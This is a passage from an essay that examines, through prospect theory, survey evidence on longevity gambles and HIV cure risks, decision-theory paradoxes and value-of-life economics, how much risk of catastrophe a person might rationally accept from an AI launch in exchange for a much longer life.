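Calculating 0.70 from the students' answers requires assuming that people treat probabilities correctly and value a year the same whether they gain or lose it. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose, drops both assumptions. It holds that people compare each outcome with a reference point, such as the lifespan they expect, and dislike losses more than they like equal gains. It also holds that they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

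Lipman and colleagues measured how their students weighed gains and losses in years of life. For the median student, losing a year mattered twice as much as gaining one. The value function had an exponent of 0.79 for years gained and 0.76 for years lost, so a second year gained or lost mattered somewhat less than the first. Their fitted curve for probabilities gives a 10% chance of a loss the weight of a 13% or 14% chance.

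With these effects removed, the standard gamble and the time trade-off no longer gave significantly different weights. But the corrected weights for the mildest illness were only about 0.5, which means slight trouble with walking would halve the value of a person's life. That is even less believable than the original 0.75. The researchers recognise that their results are far from the national figures, and want the method tested on the general public.

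Further evidence for prospect theory comes from *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), which compared five ways of measuring how people value risky outcomes. The results clearly violated the standard theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, and prospect theory fitted the data best.

Someone who weighs losses more heavily than gains might refuse to gamble with their life even if they valued a distant year as much as next year. If a lost year counts twice as much as a gained one, and nothing else about their preferences is unusual, the highest risk of death they would accept to double their remaining life is one in three. This is close to the 36% implied by an exponent of 0.65.

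It may not be rational to act on these attitudes. A patient who found that she was treating a 10% risk as if it were 13% would have good reason to correct herself. Loss aversion is easier to defend, because a person who dies now loses a life she has already planned, while she never expected to have the extra years. Bostrom's models include neither the overweighting of risk nor loss aversion.

### Eighty for certain, or a gamble

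A more direct test is to offer people a gamble on the length of their lives. In *Evidence on Individual Preferences for Longevity Risk*, Delprat, Leroux and Michaud (2013) asked 1,425 Americans aged 40 to 60 to choose between living to exactly 80 and an equal chance of dying at 70 or 90. A second question widened the gamble to 65 or 95. The researchers told everyone to assume that their health and standard of living would stay the same each year, so they had no reason to fear that the extra years would be frail.

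| Gamble | Preferred 80 for certain | Preferred the gamble | Had no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or 90 | 38.2% | 35.4% | 26.5% |
| 65 or 95 | 59.2% | 19.1% | 21.7% |

On the first question, people were almost as likely to want the gamble as to avoid it. Richer people were more cautious. Of those with incomes above $50,000, 45% chose the certain 80 years, compared with 25% of those with incomes below $25,000. Age made no clear difference, although the survey covered only a 20-year age range.

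Follow-up questions changed the certain lifespan one year at a time until people switched. Among those who switched, the average answer implies that they would give up just under half a year to avoid the first gamble and about a year to avoid the second. For someone aged 51, the survey average, this corresponds to a γ of about 0.26, the same as Bostrom's middle value.

This close match averages over a lot of disagreement, since the average person's mild risk aversion comes partly from combining cautious people with people who like to gamble. The match also strengthens the suspicion that Bostrom counts impatience twice. Even with no other aversion to risk, a 51-year-old with a 3% discount rate would give up about a year and a half to avoid the first gamble, which is three times what the average answer implies. A γ of 0.26 with no discounting fits the answers, and so does a discount rate of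 0.9% with a γ of zero, but combining a γ of 0.26 with a 3% discount rate predicts more caution than people showed.

### How old and ill people choose

Even people who are old and in hospital can be reluctant to give up time for better health. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) used a time trade-off, asking 414 patients at four American medical centres how much of a year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health rather than their current health. Of these patients, 68.6% would give up at most one month, though only 31% described their quality of life as excellent or very good. On average, they valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. However, 6% preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a full year in their current health.

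The relatives or others who would make decisions for them often overestimated how much time the patients would give up, and a fifth of these surrogates were wrong by at least three months out of the year. Patients who survived another year became slightly less willing to trade time. Anyone deciding how much risk old people should accept without asking them could easily make the same mistake as the surrogates.

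The sample is limited to patients who were well enough to be interviewed and who understood the question. But *Health values of the seriously ill*, a study of 1,438 hospital patients with about a 50% chance of dying within six months, found a similar pattern. Over a third would not give up any time for excellent health, while 9% would prefer two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current state. Survivors became less willing to give up time over the following months.

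Older people sometimes value their present health less than younger people do. Sherbourne, Keeler and colleagues (1999), in *Relationship between age and patients' current health state preferences*, found this using both methods with 17,707 adult outpatients. The difference may not be due to age itself, because older patients are also more likely to be ill.

Bostrom cites the study of patients over 80 against the idea that life much beyond seventy adds little. It supports him on that point, since most of the patients wanted to keep nearly all the time they had, even in poor health. But it also counts against his suggestion that the sick can accept a high risk because their present lives are worth less. If a patient values every month equally and would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health, a cure that added no time to her life would justify at most about an 8% risk of death.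 For most of these patients, the case for a large risk would therefore have to depend on extra years of life, which Tsevat and colleagues didn't offer them.

### Risking death for a cure

People with HIV have answered a question much closer to the woman's choice at the button. Modern drugs control the virus, but patients have to take them for life. A cure would end the need for treatment and might also end the stigma and the fear of infecting others, but it might not add many years for a patient who is doing well.

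In *What risk of death would people take to be cured of HIV*, Murray, Kratka and colleagues (2019) found that the median patient would accept a 10% risk of death for a cure, and a quarter would accept at least 50%. An overlapping team, Kratka, Ubel and colleagues, reported interviews in *HIV Cure Research* in which the median accepted risk was 30% and the middle half of the answers ranged from below 1% to 60%.

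These are large risks for a condition that people can live with, but some people in Murray's survey must have contradicted themselves. *The Importance of Social Engagement in the Development of an HIV Cure* (Noorman, de Wit and colleagues, 2023), a review of 78 papers, reports that 73% of the survey's participants would definitely or probably take a treatment with a 1% risk of death, and that 26% said the same about a treatment with a 99% risk. If that 26% all meant it, at least a quarter of the sample should have named 99% or more as the highest risk they would accept, but the 75th percentile that Murray and colleagues report is 50%.

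AJMC's *Understanding Why HIV-Positive Individuals Would or Would Not Risk Their Lives* quotes the researchers who did the interviews as saying that their study challenges the assumption that people willing to risk their lives don't understand what they are agreeing to. But people may understand a treatment well and still find it hard to put a number on the risk they would run.

The answers also don't follow the formula for acceptable risk very closely. People who expected a cure to improve their health more should have accepted more risk, but the HIV survey found no such link. People did accept more risk if they expected long-term side effects from their present drugs, which makes sense. Bostrom expects poor people to accept more risk because they have less to lose. Poorer Americans did gamble more in the survey about living to 80, but in the HIV survey people accepted more risk if they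 had jobs or were better off financially.

Patients and the people who oversee research can disagree sharply about how much risk is acceptable. In *'Well, It's the Risk of the Unknown… Right?'*, a set of interviews about HIV cure research, some people with HIV set no upper limit on risk. One policy-maker or bioethicist thought a trial would probably be too risky if more than 2–3% of patients were likely to have a very serious reaction.

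People close to death might also accept more risk because they want to help others. In *Willingness to participate in HIV research at the end of life (EOL)*, 71% of people with HIV said that if they had less than six months to live, they would try an experimental and probably high-risk treatment to help find a cure. So did 41% of people without HIV, who had no infection to cure, which suggests that much of this willingness is altruistic. That fits the objection that people want more than their own survival, but it also makes the figures a poor guide to how much risk dying people would take for their own sake.

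People who answer a hypothetical question sincerely may still act differently when the choice is real. In a Dutch study that Noorman and colleagues describe, 67% of people with HIV were willing to join cure research when asked hypothetically, but only 43% were willing when the choice was real.

### From decades to centuries

The Spanish study dealt with lives of ten years, and the oldest age at death that Delprat and colleagues offered was 95. The more recent *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* measured loss aversion by asking people to imagine gains and losses relative to living another 10 or 20 years. Bostrom applies exponents from this kind of research to a life of 1,400 years.

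The exponent might not stay the same over such a range. *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* estimated it from choices involving 27 different lifespans and got 0.415 overall, well below Bostrom's range. But the estimate seemed to depend on the units in the question, rising from 0.40 for lifespans in days to 0.51 in weeks, 0.54 in months and 0.65 in years. Additional time may lose its value more slowly as lives get longer, in which case the exponent for centuries might be higher still. Or people may respond partly to the size of the number in the question, in which case the exponent reflects how they react to numbers as much as how they value longer life.

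A life of 1,400 years is worth about 4 times as much as one of 40 years with an exponent of 0.415, and about 21 times as much with an exponent of 0.85. Depending on the exponent, the acceptable risk in the launch-now-or-never model could therefore be from 77% to 95%.

The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. A power function with γ = 0.26 fits the average answer about living to 80 and makes 1,400 years worth 14 times as much as 40. An exponential function, which has a fixed upper limit, fits that answer equally well but makes 1,400 years, or even an endless life, worth only 3.3 times as much as 40. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues found that the power function gave much better predictions than the exponential one, which is some reason to prefer it. But their respondents were comparing different ways to spend a single year, so we can't learn from their answers whether the value of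 life has a limit somewhere beyond the second century.

Small differences in people's answers can also lead to very different conclusions about how much risk they should take. Suppose two people aged 51 both want to avoid the gamble between dying at 70 and dying at 90. One would accept living to 79 and a half for certain instead, which is close to the average answer, and the other would accept 78. The first has a γ of about 0.26 and the second a γ slightly above 1. Under the power function, the first should take a very large risk of immediate death for a very long life, while the second should refuse any such risk, however long the life on offer. It would be strange for a difference of a year and a half in answers to a hypothetical question to settle so much, so it is more sensible not to use the formula for such extreme choices for either person.

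Neither gamble in that survey included a risk of immediate death, either. The worst outcome was death at 65, at least five years away for every participant. When the earlier death moved from 70 to 65, the share who preferred certainty rose from 38% to 59%, even though the later death moved from 90 to 95 to compensate. People may be even more cautious when they could die today, though the HIV surveys show that many would take that risk for something they badly want.

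Häggström suggests asking people what risk they would take to live to 1,000, which would avoid this extrapolation. A researcher could pose the question as a standard gamble, with a thousand years of good health in place of a cure. But some people with HIV gave contradictory answers about the risk, even though they knew exactly what they would be escaping. Answers about living to 1,000 would be harder to interpret.

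## Whether centuries of extra life can justify a high risk of death now

Surveys have not established how much people would value a fifth or tenth century of life, so every estimate of acceptable risk has to assume an answer. If a person would live 40 more years without an AI launch and 1,400 more after a successful one, the highest probability of catastrophe they should accept could be 97% or below 14%, depending only on how much they value the later years.

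### Four answers from the same two lifespans

| How later years count | Everyone lives exactly 40 or 1,400 more years | Same averages, constant death rates |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Power function, exponent 0.74 | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Equally, with 3% discounting | 30.1% | 44.2% |
| Exponential function, rate 0.05 | 13.5% | 32.4% |

The right-hand column follows Bostrom's models, in which some people die early and others live far beyond the average. This makes no difference in the first two rows, but with discounting, early deaths lower the average value of a life by more than late deaths raise it. An ordinary life with an average of 40 years left is then worth 18 undiscounted years instead of 23. The left-hand column is closer to reality here, because most people with an average of 40 years left die within a couple of decades of that average. A calculation with actual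 American death rates also gave 30% for a 40-year-old who discounts at 3%.

The last two rows use the same formula. At a constant discount rate κ (kappa), x years of life are worth

u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx)) / κ

which is also the standard exponential utility function. Someone who is impatient at 5% a year and someone who has less and less use for additional years can therefore accept exactly the same risk, for different reasons. When the long life is long enough to use up nearly all the available value, that risk is about e^(−40κ).

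The two lifespans and the 3% discount rate are assumptions, and the exponent of 0.74 comes from choices about decades of life, not centuries. The rate of 0.05 only illustrates how value could level off within a normal lifespan. At that rate, 40 more years are worth 86% as much as living forever, and 80 more years are worth 98%.

That is more cautious than most people seem to be. A 51-year-old with this rate would give up 2.4 years to avoid the gamble between dying at 70 and dying at 90, about five times the average answer in the survey. The exponential function that fits the survey average has a rate of 0.009, which gives an acceptable risk of 70%.

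If the value of a longer life has a limit, so does the risk of death worth accepting for it. Someone who expects to live 40 more years, and thinks they would be worth half as much as the longest life imaginable, should never accept more than a 50% risk, whether she stands to live 1,400 years or a billion. To accept a 90% risk, she has to think the longer life is worth at least ten times the life she already expects.

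### When a power function forbids any risk

A power function has no ceiling when the curvature parameter γ is below 1, but the acceptable risk still falls quickly as γ rises. It is 83% at γ = 0.5, 51% at 0.8, 16% at 0.95, and zero at 1 or above.

At γ = 2, for example, the value of x years is −1/x, which is −0.025 for 40 years and about −0.0007 for 1,400, so the longer life is slightly better. But −1/x falls without limit as x approaches zero, so immediate death is infinitely bad, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs any finite gain. The same is true at γ = 1, where the value is the logarithm of x, which also falls without limit.

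The refusal depends heavily on how quickly a failed launch would kill everyone, and very little on distant centuries. Someone with a γ of 2 could accept a risk of about 1 in 15,000 if it took a day, but only about 1 in 360,000 if it took an hour. It makes no sense for a difference of less than a day to change the acceptable risk so much.

Counting years from birth avoids this problem. The 45-year-old woman's possible lifespans are then 45, 85 and 1,445 years, and her acceptable risk at γ = 2 is 51%. So a person can care much less about later years without refusing all risk. Applying a γ of 1 or more to the years the woman has left describes her preferences poorly.

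### Bostrom's results with risk aversion

Bostrom adds risk aversion over life-years to a model that already includes 3% discounting and a life twice as good after the launch. With γ at 0.26, the best waits and the risks at launch are:

| Safety progress per year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now, at 20% | Launch now, at 50% | Never launch |
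| 1% | 4 days, 20% | 4.4 years, 47.9% | 31.7 years, 58.1% |
| 10% | 1.1 years, 17.9% | 8.4 years, 20.6% | 12.5 years, 21.4% |
| 50% | 2.3 years, 4.1% | 3.6 years, 4.2% | 4.2 years, 4.2% |

Without risk aversion, people would launch immediately with a 20% risk and 10% progress, or with a 50% risk and 1% progress. Most of the other waits in the table are a few months to a few years longer.

The four-day wait is a side effect of the power function, which gives enormous weight to the first moments of life. People therefore gain a lot from a few more days before the gamble, even if safety barely improves. The top row should also contain short waits under the model's formula, including one of about 1.7 years at a 50% risk. Bostrom seems to have filled in that row using the simpler rule that people never gain by waiting if safety isn't improving.

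This also brings back the worry that people would never launch. Suppose the risk is 50% and safety improves by only 0.1% a year. The best plan is to wait 1.9 years. If people repeat the calculation after that wait, counting only the years still ahead of them, they will find they should wait nearly another 1.9 years, and so on for decades. They can avoid this by sticking to the original plan or by counting the years they have already lived.

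Bostrom concludes that "even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the overall picture". But he tests the risk-aversion parameter γ only at 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35. In the launch-now-or-never model without discounting, the acceptable risk stays between 90% and 95% across that range.

His conclusion about timing holds up fairly well over a wider range of γ, since the best wait is still only a few years. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% safety progress, the best wait in his model rises from 1.1 years to 3.2 at γ = 0.5, and to 5.7 at γ = 0.8, when people would launch at an 11% risk. The choice between launching now and never launching is more sensitive to γ. With his discounting and doubled quality of life, the acceptable risk falls from 61% at γ = 0.26 to 23% at γ = 0.8. If life after the launch were no better than life now, the acceptable risk would be only 35% even at γ = 0.26.

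He also tries an exponential function and finds broadly similar waits. But he sets its rate at only 0.004, to match the power function's curvature at the size of the prize, about 65 years after discounting and adjusting for quality. At that point the exponential function has reached only 23% of its ceiling, so the test leaves out anyone for whom the value of a longer life really does level off. Bostrom acknowledges that the exponential function can imply much more caution when people discount lightly and expect a far better life.

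### The trouble with having no ceiling

If the value of a longer life never levels off, a person should accept very strange gambles. *The Lifespan Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a thought experiment, based on an argument by Wei Dai, in which someone has an 80% chance of living for a number of years written as 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and otherwise dies within the hour. For a penny, she can lower the 80% to 79.99992% and raise the number of years she lives, if she survives, to 10 to the power of the original number. This looks like a wonderful bargain, and so does each similar trade after it. After about 2.3 billion such trades, her chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

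She would make the same trades if she valued only the logarithm of her lifespan. The first trade raises that logarithm from ten billion to a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Yudkowsky admitted that the dilemma confused him, and that his intuitions got stranger the harder he tried to use them to find an answer. One reader proposed refusing the trade at some arbitrary step, arguing that our brains were never built to have consistent preferences about such things.

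In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a series of smaller gambles. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

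"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" proves that any way of ranking gambles by their prizes and the chances of winning them has at least one of three faults. A reckless ranking prefers a tiny chance of a large enough prize to any sure thing, however good. A timid ranking sometimes turns down any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in the chance of winning it. An inconsistent ranking puts A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

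Valuing every year equally is reckless. A power function with an exponent of 0.74 is also reckless, since under it each trade multiplies the value of the prize by 5.5 and reduces the chance of getting it by only a thousandth. The exponential function with a rate of 0.05 is timid. Someone who used it would take three trades, reaching 1,000 years, and turn down the fourth even if it offered a trillion years.

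Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity has drawbacks too, though it may sound like common sense. In their example, a plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. Changing it to save ten times as many people in 99% of the cases where it works, and one fewer in the other 1%, is surely an improvement. After a thousand such changes, with the losses always falling in the same 1%, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid rule can rank this final plan below the original, even though every change was an improvement.

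They doubt that there is a ceiling on the value of extra years of happy life, and they find a ceiling even less plausible for other goods, such as the number of lives saved. A launch affects both how long people live and how many people die. A planner could put a ceiling on the value of each person's lifespan and still count a billion deaths as a thousand times as bad as a million.

The woman at the button faces a much less extreme choice than the devil's victim. Her prize is 35 times as long as the life she has, and at the 97% limit she has a 3% chance of getting it. She could accept those odds and still refuse the devil. With an exponential rate of 0.0001, for instance, she would turn down his sixth trade but accept a risk of up to 96.9% at the button. The paradox is a good reason to think that the value of a longer life eventually levels off, but it doesn't show whether that happens after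 eighty years or eighty thousand.

How people value extra years matters more if superintelligence might make them immortal. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless rule ranks any chance of an infinite prize above every finite one. If every year counts equally, and a successful launch has a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing endless life, a person who would otherwise live a finite time should accept any risk short of certain death. Bostrom leaves such possibilities out of his calculations and notes in a footnote that, if he included them, life expectancy might be infinite both with and without AGI.

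The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers a simpler response in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024). He argues that we can rationally stop using the theory when it leads to paradox, as people managed without it for most of history. This is sensible advice for someone bargaining with the devil, but it is less useful in the button case, because a 35-fold gain is not obviously huge enough to make the theory fail. A patient with a few weeks to live may face a gain of that size when considering surgery.

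### Giving extra weight to the worst outcome

All the calculations so far follow expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks this leaves out how much a person cares about the worst case. Two people could reasonably differ on that even if they agreed on how good and how likely each outcome is.

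In Buchak's theory, a person first counts what they are sure to get, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For a cautious person, r might square the probability. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) gives the example of a man choosing between a dull, stable job worth 4 and a risky start-up worth 4.01 on average. With squared probabilities, the start-up is worth only 3.10, so he takes the job.

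If we treat the 40 and 1,400 years as exact, the woman's launch is worth r(1 − p) × V₁ in this theory. When r is the square, this gives

acceptable risk = 1 − √(V₀ / V₁)

With equal value per year, her acceptable risk falls from 97% to 83%. It falls from 93% to 73% with the power function, from 30% to 16% with 3% discounting, and from 13.5% to 7% with the exponential function. These reductions matter, but less than switching from the power function to the exponential. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, under this theory, even a very risk-averse r can't prevent recklessness unless utility also has a ceiling.

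The best-known evidence for Buchak's view is the Allais paradox. In a lottery with 100 tickets, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. Many choose the certain million. But if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many switch to the gamble. This violates expected utility theory, because the change affects both options equally. In Buchak's theory, a cautious person can value a guarantee that only the first choice offers. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, accepts that most people choose this way, but notes that it may have no bearing on whether they should.

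Defenders of expected utility can also count regret as part of an outcome. Someone who loses a gamble after turning down a sure million feels a regret that a loser who never had that option doesn't, so the two outcomes differ in value. Buchak rejects this, arguing that her theory is more than expected utility with more complicated outcomes. A second objection is that the cautious people her theory permits can make a series of choices that guarantees them a loss. She replies that none of these arguments establishes that only maximizing expected utility is rational.

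A third objection seems stronger. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, argue that a person who finds two options equally good should not mind if a coin decides between them. Someone who squares probabilities and values every year equally finds 40 certain years exactly as good as a launch with an 83% risk of immediate death. Yet she values a coin toss between the two at only about 23 certain years. Her preference for the launch over the coin toss is hard to defend as caution, because the coin toss halves her risk of immediate death to 42%.

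However, Bottomley and Williamson also criticize the orthodox theory. They complain that neither theory lets a person's attitude to risk depend on what is at stake. Someone might reasonably go by the average outcome when a few months of life are at stake, but not when their whole life is. A common argument for going by the average is that it gives the best results over many gambles, but there are no further gambles if the first launch kills everyone.

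### Is seventy years enough?

The choice of theory matters less than whether a person has good reason to value the later centuries. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is bad but living beyond it is not much better. He distinguishes this from the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which is mostly about fairness to people who miss a normal lifespan. If everyone lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, but on the full cup view, living past seventy would still add little.

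On the strictest version, the woman of forty-five has at most 25 valuable years ahead of her, with or without superintelligence. If she would lose two of those years on average to illness and accidents, and a launch would prevent that, she could accept a risk of up to 2/25, or 8%. A man of seventy-five would have no valuable years left, so neither a longer life nor an earlier death would count for him.

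A looser version of this view lowers the acceptable risk much less, and it supports real caution only if years after seventy are worth almost nothing. Suppose each year after seventy is worth a tenth of an earlier one. The woman's ordinary 40 years then count as 26.5, and her 1,400 count as 162.5, so she should still accept a risk of up to 84%. If the later years are worth a hundredth as much as earlier ones, the limit is 35%.

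Bostrom replies that the view confuses age with frailty. People now associate being old with pain, loneliness and the loss of their abilities and friends, so more years like that may understandably have limited appeal. A launch is supposed to bring youthful health, with friends and family still alive. He asks why years in those conditions should stop being valuable just because seventy have passed. This seems right, and it removes most of the view's appeal. But other reasons to doubt the value of later centuries apply even to people in perfect health.

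### Boredom

The philosopher Bernard Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. As *Would immortality be desirable* (2012) retells it, Elina Makropulos is 42 when her father gives her an elixir that lets her live another 300 years without ageing. She could then take it again, but she is bored with her existence and chooses to die.

Williams thought this would happen to anyone. In his view, we are kept going by desires that give us a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to finish a book or raise a child. If our characters stay much the same, we will eventually run out of such desires. If our characters change enough to supply new ones, it is doubtful that we now have reason to want the life ahead. Speaks (2006), in *Is immortality desirable*, notes that Williams still thought it rational to avoid death for a while, though he called endless life "unlivable".

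The philosopher A. G. Gorman defends a weaker conclusion, that some people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living forever but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

If everyone became as bored as Elina after another 300 years and could then choose to die, they would get 300 more years instead of 1,400, and the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 87%. If boredom set in after a century, it would be 60%. Boredom would lower the acceptable risk much further only if it came soon or if people couldn't choose to die. One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined losing his lust for life, asking for permission to kill himself, and being refused. In that case the extra centuries could be worse than nothing.

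### Becoming someone else

Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) suggests a different reason for caution. He argues that a person's present stake in a future benefit depends partly on how closely her mind now is linked to her mind at that later time, through memories, intentions and character. He uses this to explain why the death of a young adult seems worse than that of a newborn, who loses more years but has hardly any psychological connection to the adult it would become.

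At nine hundred, the woman of forty-five might remember almost nothing of her present life and care about none of the same things. If so, she has less reason now to risk her next forty years for the sake of her later self, even if the two are strictly the same person.

We can estimate the effect by assuming that the links fade at a constant rate. The acceptable risk is 25% if they halve every 20 years, 57% if they halve every 50 years, 76% for every century, and 94% for every 500 years. Nobody has measured how quickly they would fade over such periods, and a superintelligence that could rejuvenate the brain might also help people keep their memories.

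The arithmetic is the same as for discounting, but this is a better reason to discount than impatience. It still applies only from her present point of view. She might want to refuse the gamble at forty-five, but at nine hundred she would be just as attached to her next forty years as she is now to these, and would probably be very glad that someone had taken the risk. A planner who cares about people alive today therefore has to decide whether to weigh their interests as they are now or over their whole lives.

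## What economists estimate longer life is worth

Many people trade money against small risks to their lives, though few ever choose between 40 years of life and 1,400. For example, they take dangerous jobs for higher pay or spend more on a safer car. Economists use these choices to estimate the value of a statistical life, and from that the value of a year of life. Jones's model of AI and growth relies on an estimate of this kind.

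### From wages to the value of a year

*The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) gives an example. Suppose workers want an extra $500 a year to accept a job with a 1-in-10,000 higher annual chance of a fatal accident. Among 10,000 such workers, one more will die each year on average, and together they receive an extra $5 million a year. The value of a statistical life is therefore $5 million. Economists do the same calculation with products that reduce the risk of a fatal injury.

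Murphy and Topel base their own estimates on $6.3 million, the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at the time. Jones divided a more recent figure, $10 million, by 40 remaining years to get his $250,000 for a year of life. Discounting the later years at 3% reduces the 40 years to the equivalent of about 23, each worth roughly $430,000.

Murphy and Topel also break down the value of a year of life. Their example is a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000 a year at $30 an hour. They value his free time at the same wage, which brings his "full income" to $120,000. They then add about $253,000, because most of his consumption and free time is worth more to him than the last dollar he spends or the last hour he has off, for a total of $373,000. The added amount is hard to estimate, and the total ranges from $169,000 to $731,000 under other assumptions they consider.

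The value of all the years a person has left rises in early adulthood and then falls. In one model, it reaches $7 million near age 30, then drops to $5 million at 50 and $2 million by 70. Many official calculations nevertheless use one figure for every adult. Nielsen, Chilton and McDonald (2026), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*, calculate that lowering someone's risk of death this year by 4 in 10,000 adds 7.5 days to life expectancy at age 30 but only 2.3 days at 70. At $10 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth $4,000 at either age, which values a year of life at about $200,000 for the 30-year-old and $650,000 for the 70-year-old. This difference follows from using the same figure at both ages and is not evidence that older people enjoy their years more.

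In Murphy and Topel's model, a woman with a lifelong partial paralysis would pay as much to live longer as anyone else with her income, because the paralysis reduces her enjoyment of money as much as her enjoyment of life. They quote government advisers who had found no published study in which disabled or chronically ill people would pay less. Since these figures measure life against money, and illness can change the value of both, we can't use them to tell whether ill people have less to lose from a launch.

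### Gains in the past, and what people spend to survive

American life expectancy at birth rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century. Murphy and Topel estimate that this was worth over $1.2 million to the average American alive in 2000. A man of 30 could expect 11.3 more years of life than a man of 30 in 1900, and they estimate that he would value those years at about $1 million. That is about $90,000 a year, far less than $373,000, because the extra years would come in old age, decades away.

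They value the gains between 1970 and 2000 at $95 trillion, while the cost of medical care rose by about $35 trillion. About two-thirds of the $95 trillion went to people alive in 2000, and the rest to people not yet born, whom the person-affecting view would leave out. They value a future 10% cut in deaths from every cause at $18.5 trillion, not counting the cost of achieving it.

If life is worth this much, people ought to spend more on protecting it as they get richer. Jones and a colleague had worked out how much more well before his papers on AI. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, start from the fact that health care took 5.2% of American spending in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000. They ask how a planner would divide income between health care, which buys extra years, and everything else, which makes each year better. At the best division,

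health spending / other spending = η_h / η_c

Here η_h is the percentage rise in life expectancy from 1% more health spending, and η_c is the percentage rise in the value of a year of life from 1% more spending on everything else. As people get richer, η_c falls quickly, because a third car adds little to the value of a year. With the utility function that Jones later used for AI and a γ of 2, η_c is 1/6 at today's American consumption and 1/13 at twice that level. If η_h stayed the same, doubling consumption would raise the best share of spending for health from 15% to about 28%.

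In most of Hall and Jones's simulations, the optimal share of spending to devote to health exceeds 30% by 2050. They also calculate that in 2000, saving a year of life through more health spending cost about $39,000 for people in their early fifties and $379,000 for people in their early nineties. The first figure is well below most estimates of what a year of life is worth, so they suspect that Americans spent too little on health.

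The argument depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which γ measures. When γ is close to 1, the best share of income to spend on health slowly falls instead of rising. Richer people within the United States also don't spend a larger share of their income on health, which is some evidence against the argument. Hall and Jones reply that insurance limits people's choices. This is plausible, but it leaves their prediction untested for individuals.

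Even if they are right, rising health spending reveals little about how much people would value living for centuries. They point out that their result would hold even if extra years lost value very quickly, as long as the loss followed a power function. The spending their model recommends also buys little time, with life expectancy reaching only about 81.5 by 2050. People may pay more and more for a few extra years without much wanting hundreds.

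### What slower ageing would be worth

The estimate closest to the hopes for superintelligence is in Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*. They extend Murphy and Topel's model, with $11.5 million as the average value of a statistical life, and compare several ways of improving old age. In one, people live longer but their health declines as it does now, like the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*. In another, named after Peter Pan, ageing itself slows, so people live longer and stay healthy longer. A 40-year-old would value additional years of life expectancy as follows:

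| Extra year | Longer life, same decline in health | Slower ageing |
|---|---|---|
| First | $199,400 | $333,900 |
| Tenth | $149,100 | $286,300 |
| Twentieth | $105,900 | $236,100 |
| Thirtieth | $74,300 | $189,600 |

Each further year is worth less in both columns, mainly because it arrives later. The value falls by 63% between the first year and the thirtieth if health declines as it does now, but by only 43% if ageing slows. Extra years are worth more to someone well enough to enjoy them, and good health is also worth more when a person will have it for longer.

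Curing one disease also makes curing others more valuable. Preventing a woman's cancer at 80 does her little good if she will die of heart disease at 75. Murphy and Topel found that the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 had made further progress 18% more valuable. A superintelligence that cured many diseases at once would therefore be worth more than the sum of what each cure would be worth alone.

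Scott and colleagues estimate that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion to the United States, of which $29.7 trillion would go to people already alive. Adding ten years this way would be worth $366.8 trillion, including $291.9 trillion for people already alive.

These totals look too low given the individual values behind them. Divided among about 325 million Americans, $29.7 trillion is about $91,000 each, yet the same paper values the first extra year at $178,700 for a newborn and at more for adults. Multiplying its individual values by the population at each age gives roughly $100 trillion. Part of the gap may exist because a slowdown in aging that gives a newborn one more year gives less to someone already old. The trillion-dollar figures are best read as a sign that the gains are very large.

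*What is the Longevity Dividend?*, a page from the American Federation for Aging Research, still gives an older and much smaller estimate, which values delayed ageing at $7.1 trillion over fifty years for 2.2 extra years of life. Scott and colleagues got $21 trillion for two extra years even after matching that estimate's discount rate, value of life and age range. They attribute the remaining difference to the older estimate's assumption that the improvement would happen gradually.

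Newer work has applied the same approach elsewhere. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity* (Scott, Ashwin and colleagues) estimates that one more year of life expectancy is worth about 4% to 5% of GDP a year in a range of countries. *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value* (Felizzi, 2026) models Swiss people who slow their ageing from age 50, as measured by chemical marks on their DNA. In the most optimistic case, this is worth 3.2 million Swiss francs to each person, before discounting, and saves the health system about 132,000 francs over 40 years. Nobody yet knows how to achieve that result. In the trial Felizzi draws on, eating less slowed the pace of ageing by about 1%.

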